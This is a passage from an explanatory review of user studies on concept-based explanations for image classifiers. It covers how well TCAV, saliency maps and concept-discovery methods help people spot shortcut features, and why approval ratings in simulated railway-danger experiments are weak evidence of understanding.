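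The fox result is therefore a reason to test concept explanations, but it isn't evidence that they work. Colin and colleagues also compared each method's usefulness with its result on a deletion test and found at most a weak relationship, possibly a negative one. So a method can do well on a deletion test and still not help people predict what the classifier will do.

### Looking for a shortcut with and without a warning

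Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers, some of which used a planted shortcut. The researchers warned only one of two groups that there might be a shortcut. Participants saw TCAV scores, saliency maps from a method called SmoothGrad, the training pictures that had most influenced an answer, or only the classifier's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

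| Explanation | No warning: normal classifier | No warning: shortcut | Warning: normal classifier | Warning: shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rejected the classifier with the shortcut only when they had both the warning and TCAV scores. Without a warning, no explanation led to a clear rejection. They claim this positive result only for visible shortcuts. The result agrees with their automated tests, in which TCAV did not reveal shortcuts missing from the list of concepts.

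The result is less decisive if we compare the two classifiers instead of looking only at the one with the shortcut. With both TCAV and SmoothGrad, the median rating was one point lower for the classifier with the shortcut than for the normal one, whether or not people had a warning. The warning seems to have made people who saw TCAV scores rate both classifiers lower, which took the rating for the one with the shortcut below the middle of the scale. Medians on a five-point scale are crude and may hide real differences, but these give little reason to think that TCAV was better than SmoothGrad at helping people tell the two classifiers apart.

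A recommendation is also an indirect measure of what people noticed. Sixt and colleagues report that in their pilot studies, people called a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may likewise have spotted the shortcut and decided the classifier was good enough anyway. Others may have rated it lower for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

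### Why some studies find a benefit and others do not

The tasks differ in how easily an explanation can separate the shortcut from other features. In Colin and colleagues' husky task, the animal and the background occupy different parts of the picture, so a highlight on the snow suggests that the classifier relies on the background. In Sixt and colleagues' task, colour, shape and leg position are harder to separate because they all lie on the same blocks. Sixt and colleagues' concept explanations relied on highlighted regions, much as a saliency map does, so the layout of the pictures may account for more of the difference in results than the kind of explanation.

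Müller and Klausing note that in studies that found a benefit, the shortcut was often a single feature, such as a watermark, that fits into a small patch. Once people see the patch, they know both what the classifier used and that it shouldn't have used it. A relationship such as "close to the tracks" can't be cut out into a patch. Every picture that illustrates it also contains a person, a place and an action, and the viewer has to work out which of them the pictures have in common.

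But separating features within a picture isn't enough for people to tell which ones matter. Kim and colleagues' captions were always at the bottom of the picture, and participants still could not tell from the maps whether the classifier relied on them. They had to compare the importance of two features, both of which might be highlighted. By contrast, Colin and colleagues' participants also saw which pictures the classifier got wrong, and could check a suspected rule against the classifier's answers over three rounds.

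The other large difference is how much people know beforehand. Sixt and colleagues gave their participants a list of five attributes to consider, and the workers in the caption study knew that the answer was either the picture or the caption. In practice, nobody supplies such a list. Adebayo and colleagues' unwarned group is closest to that situation, and none of the explanations led that group to reject the classifier.

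### Recognising what a concept shows

Before people can draw conclusions from a discovered concept, they have to see what its pictures have in common. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 41 participants from Prolific in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. They compared ACE, MCD and their own method, HU-MCD, which gets its segments from the Segment Anything Model, a program that outlines objects.

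Each participant saw a picture with one region highlighted and five groups of pictures, each representing a different concept from the same class. Participants had to choose the group the region belonged to. They also said which of the five concepts they could recognise and described those in one or two words.

| Method | Regions matched to the right concept | Concepts that people called recognisable | Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | Similarity of descriptions of different concepts |
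|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Choosing one group at random would be correct 20 per cent of the time. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded participants who scored below that, which probably raises all three percentages a little. HU-MCD's lead is much too large to come from these exclusions.

The last two columns compare people's descriptions using a program that measures how similar words are in meaning. A good method should score high in the first and low in the second. MCD's two scores are almost equal, which suggests that people often used similar words for different concepts. This also explains why people called half of its concepts recognisable but matched fewer than a third of the regions. If three of a zebra's concepts all look like "stripes", each is easy to recognise but hard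 to tell from the others.

The researchers measured whether participants' descriptions agreed with each other, not whether they were accurate. Participants could all describe a concept as "wheel" even if the classifier's activations for it follow dark circles rather than wheels.

HU-MCD's concepts may be easy to recognise partly because the outlining program was trained on outlines that people drew, so its segments tend to match what people already see as separate objects or parts. A classifier need not divide a picture in the same way. If it relies on a mixture of wheel, shadow and road surface, cut-outs of wheels would be easy to understand but would leave out part of what the classifier uses.

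One of HU-MCD's concepts for the tailed frog was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frog in photographs. Someone who recognises the hands has found a possible shortcut but doesn't yet know whether the classifier relies on it.

### Ratings of a simulated railway system

Many studies ask people how good an explanation or a classifier seems. Two experiments at Dresden University of Technology show what can influence such ratings. In both, participants assessed a system that seemed to decide whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The researchers wrote the system's answers themselves instead of using a real classifier, and chose pictures to represent the concepts it had supposedly used.

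In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 participants rated how well the system had done its job in 60 cases, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each case included five concept pictures. For example, for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, a precise set showed other people walking on the tracks, while a more general set showed people doing various things on the tracks.

| Concept pictures | Average rating |
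|---|---|
| Same action and same relation to the tracks | 62.8 |
| Same wrong action every time, right relation to the tracks | 56.6 |
| Various actions, right relation to the tracks | 54.8 |
| Right action, various relations to the tracks | 39.9 |
| Only a surface feature in common, such as red clothing | 31.9 |

Participants clearly cared about the relation to the tracks, but they did not rate a system that seemed to recognise "being on the tracks" in general any higher than one that seemed to misclassify walking as standing every time. When they complained about the match between the concept pictures and the photograph, they usually said it was too loose and never that it was too close.

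The ratings also depended heavily on whether people agreed with the system's answer. When the system said "dangerous", precise concept pictures got an average rating of 90.8 if people agreed and 40.7 if they disagreed. Even irrelevant pictures got 44.3 if people agreed, more than precise ones did if they disagreed. Müller had told participants that they could weigh the answer and the explanation as they liked, so this wasn't a mistake on their part, but it makes the rating a poor measure of the explanation alone.

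### Keeping an irrelevant background

Müller and Klausing used the same kind of system to test a shortcut directly. They told 59 participants that the concept pictures activated the system in a similar way to the photograph. If all five pictures share a feature, the system seems to use it, but if the feature varies, the system seems to ignore it.

The researchers varied four features independently. Three affected how much danger the person was in: their distance from the tracks, the direction they faced and what they were doing. The fourth, the background, was irrelevant because all the photographs came from one railway testing site. For each feature, either all five concept pictures matched the photograph or only two or three did.

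| Feature | Rating when all pictures kept it | Rating when it varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. People therefore rated the system higher for keeping relevant features, but did not rate it lower for keeping the background. When the distance varied, they gave significantly higher ratings if the background stayed the same. This combination should cause the most concern, because the system seems to have replaced a relevant feature with an irrelevant one.

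Forty of the 59 participants showed a difference of less than 5 points for the background, 14 preferred it to stay the same, and 5 preferred it to vary. The average was therefore not simply the result of opposing preferences cancelling out. All participants had heard explicitly in the instruction video that concept pictures could be too similar, and that this would raise doubts about whether the system could recognise danger elsewhere.

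Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether the pictures showed the features that matter for danger, which is an easier question than the one they were asked, about what the system had learned. Someone who does this will ignore the background, because it has nothing to do with danger, and will miss that the system is using it. The ratings can't show whether participants failed to notice the repeated background or noticed it and didn't mind.

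### Approval ratings as evidence

As in the earlier example of the wolf classifier, people can prefer a false explanation to a true one that reveals a shortcut. The Dresden ratings suggest that this could also happen with concept pictures. Suppose a real classifier judges danger by the background and ignores distance. A faithful explanation would show pictures with the same background and various distances, while a false one could show the same distance and various backgrounds. If people responded as they did in Dresden, they would rate the false explanation higher, because keeping the distance constant raises their ratings far more than keeping the background constant.

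Users' ratings are also a poor test of the classifier. If an explanation reveals a shortcut and users don't complain, a developer might conclude that nothing is wrong. Yet most participants in Müller and Klausing's study did not rate the system lower even when all five pictures had the same background. Müller and Klausing point out that real cases would be harder to spot, since the pictures might share only sunny weather or a rural setting.

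Approval ratings can still show whether people find an explanation clear or think it takes too long to read. A low rating can also lead to a useful discovery if researchers ask for the reason, as when a doctor objected to the importance of an aneurysm in Kim and colleagues' eye-disease model. But to find out whether people understand what a classifier relies on, researchers have to ask a question with a known right answer, as Sixt and colleagues did.

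The Dresden experiments could not test whether people can tell what a classifier relies on, because the simulated system didn't rely on anything. Each set of concept pictures in Müller and Klausing's study appeared once with the answer "dangerous" and once with "not dangerous". This gave the researchers full control over what the explanation seemed to reveal, but participants could not be right or wrong about the system. They also never saw the system fail in a new place, an experience that might have taught them to distrust a repeated background. Müller notes that real explanation methods would probably not produce such tidy sets of pictures.

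The participants came from a university pool and received course credit or 10 euros an hour. Their ages ranged from 19 to 68 across the two studies, but the average was under 30 and most were women. More importantly, they were not railway experts. According to Müller, train drivers consider what people are doing and what they seem to intend, but these participants gave little weight to either. Specialists in machine learning might also be more suspicious of a repeated background. The Dresden results are therefore good evidence of how newcomers rate an explanation, but much weaker evidence of how engineers and safety inspectors would rate one when checking a real system.
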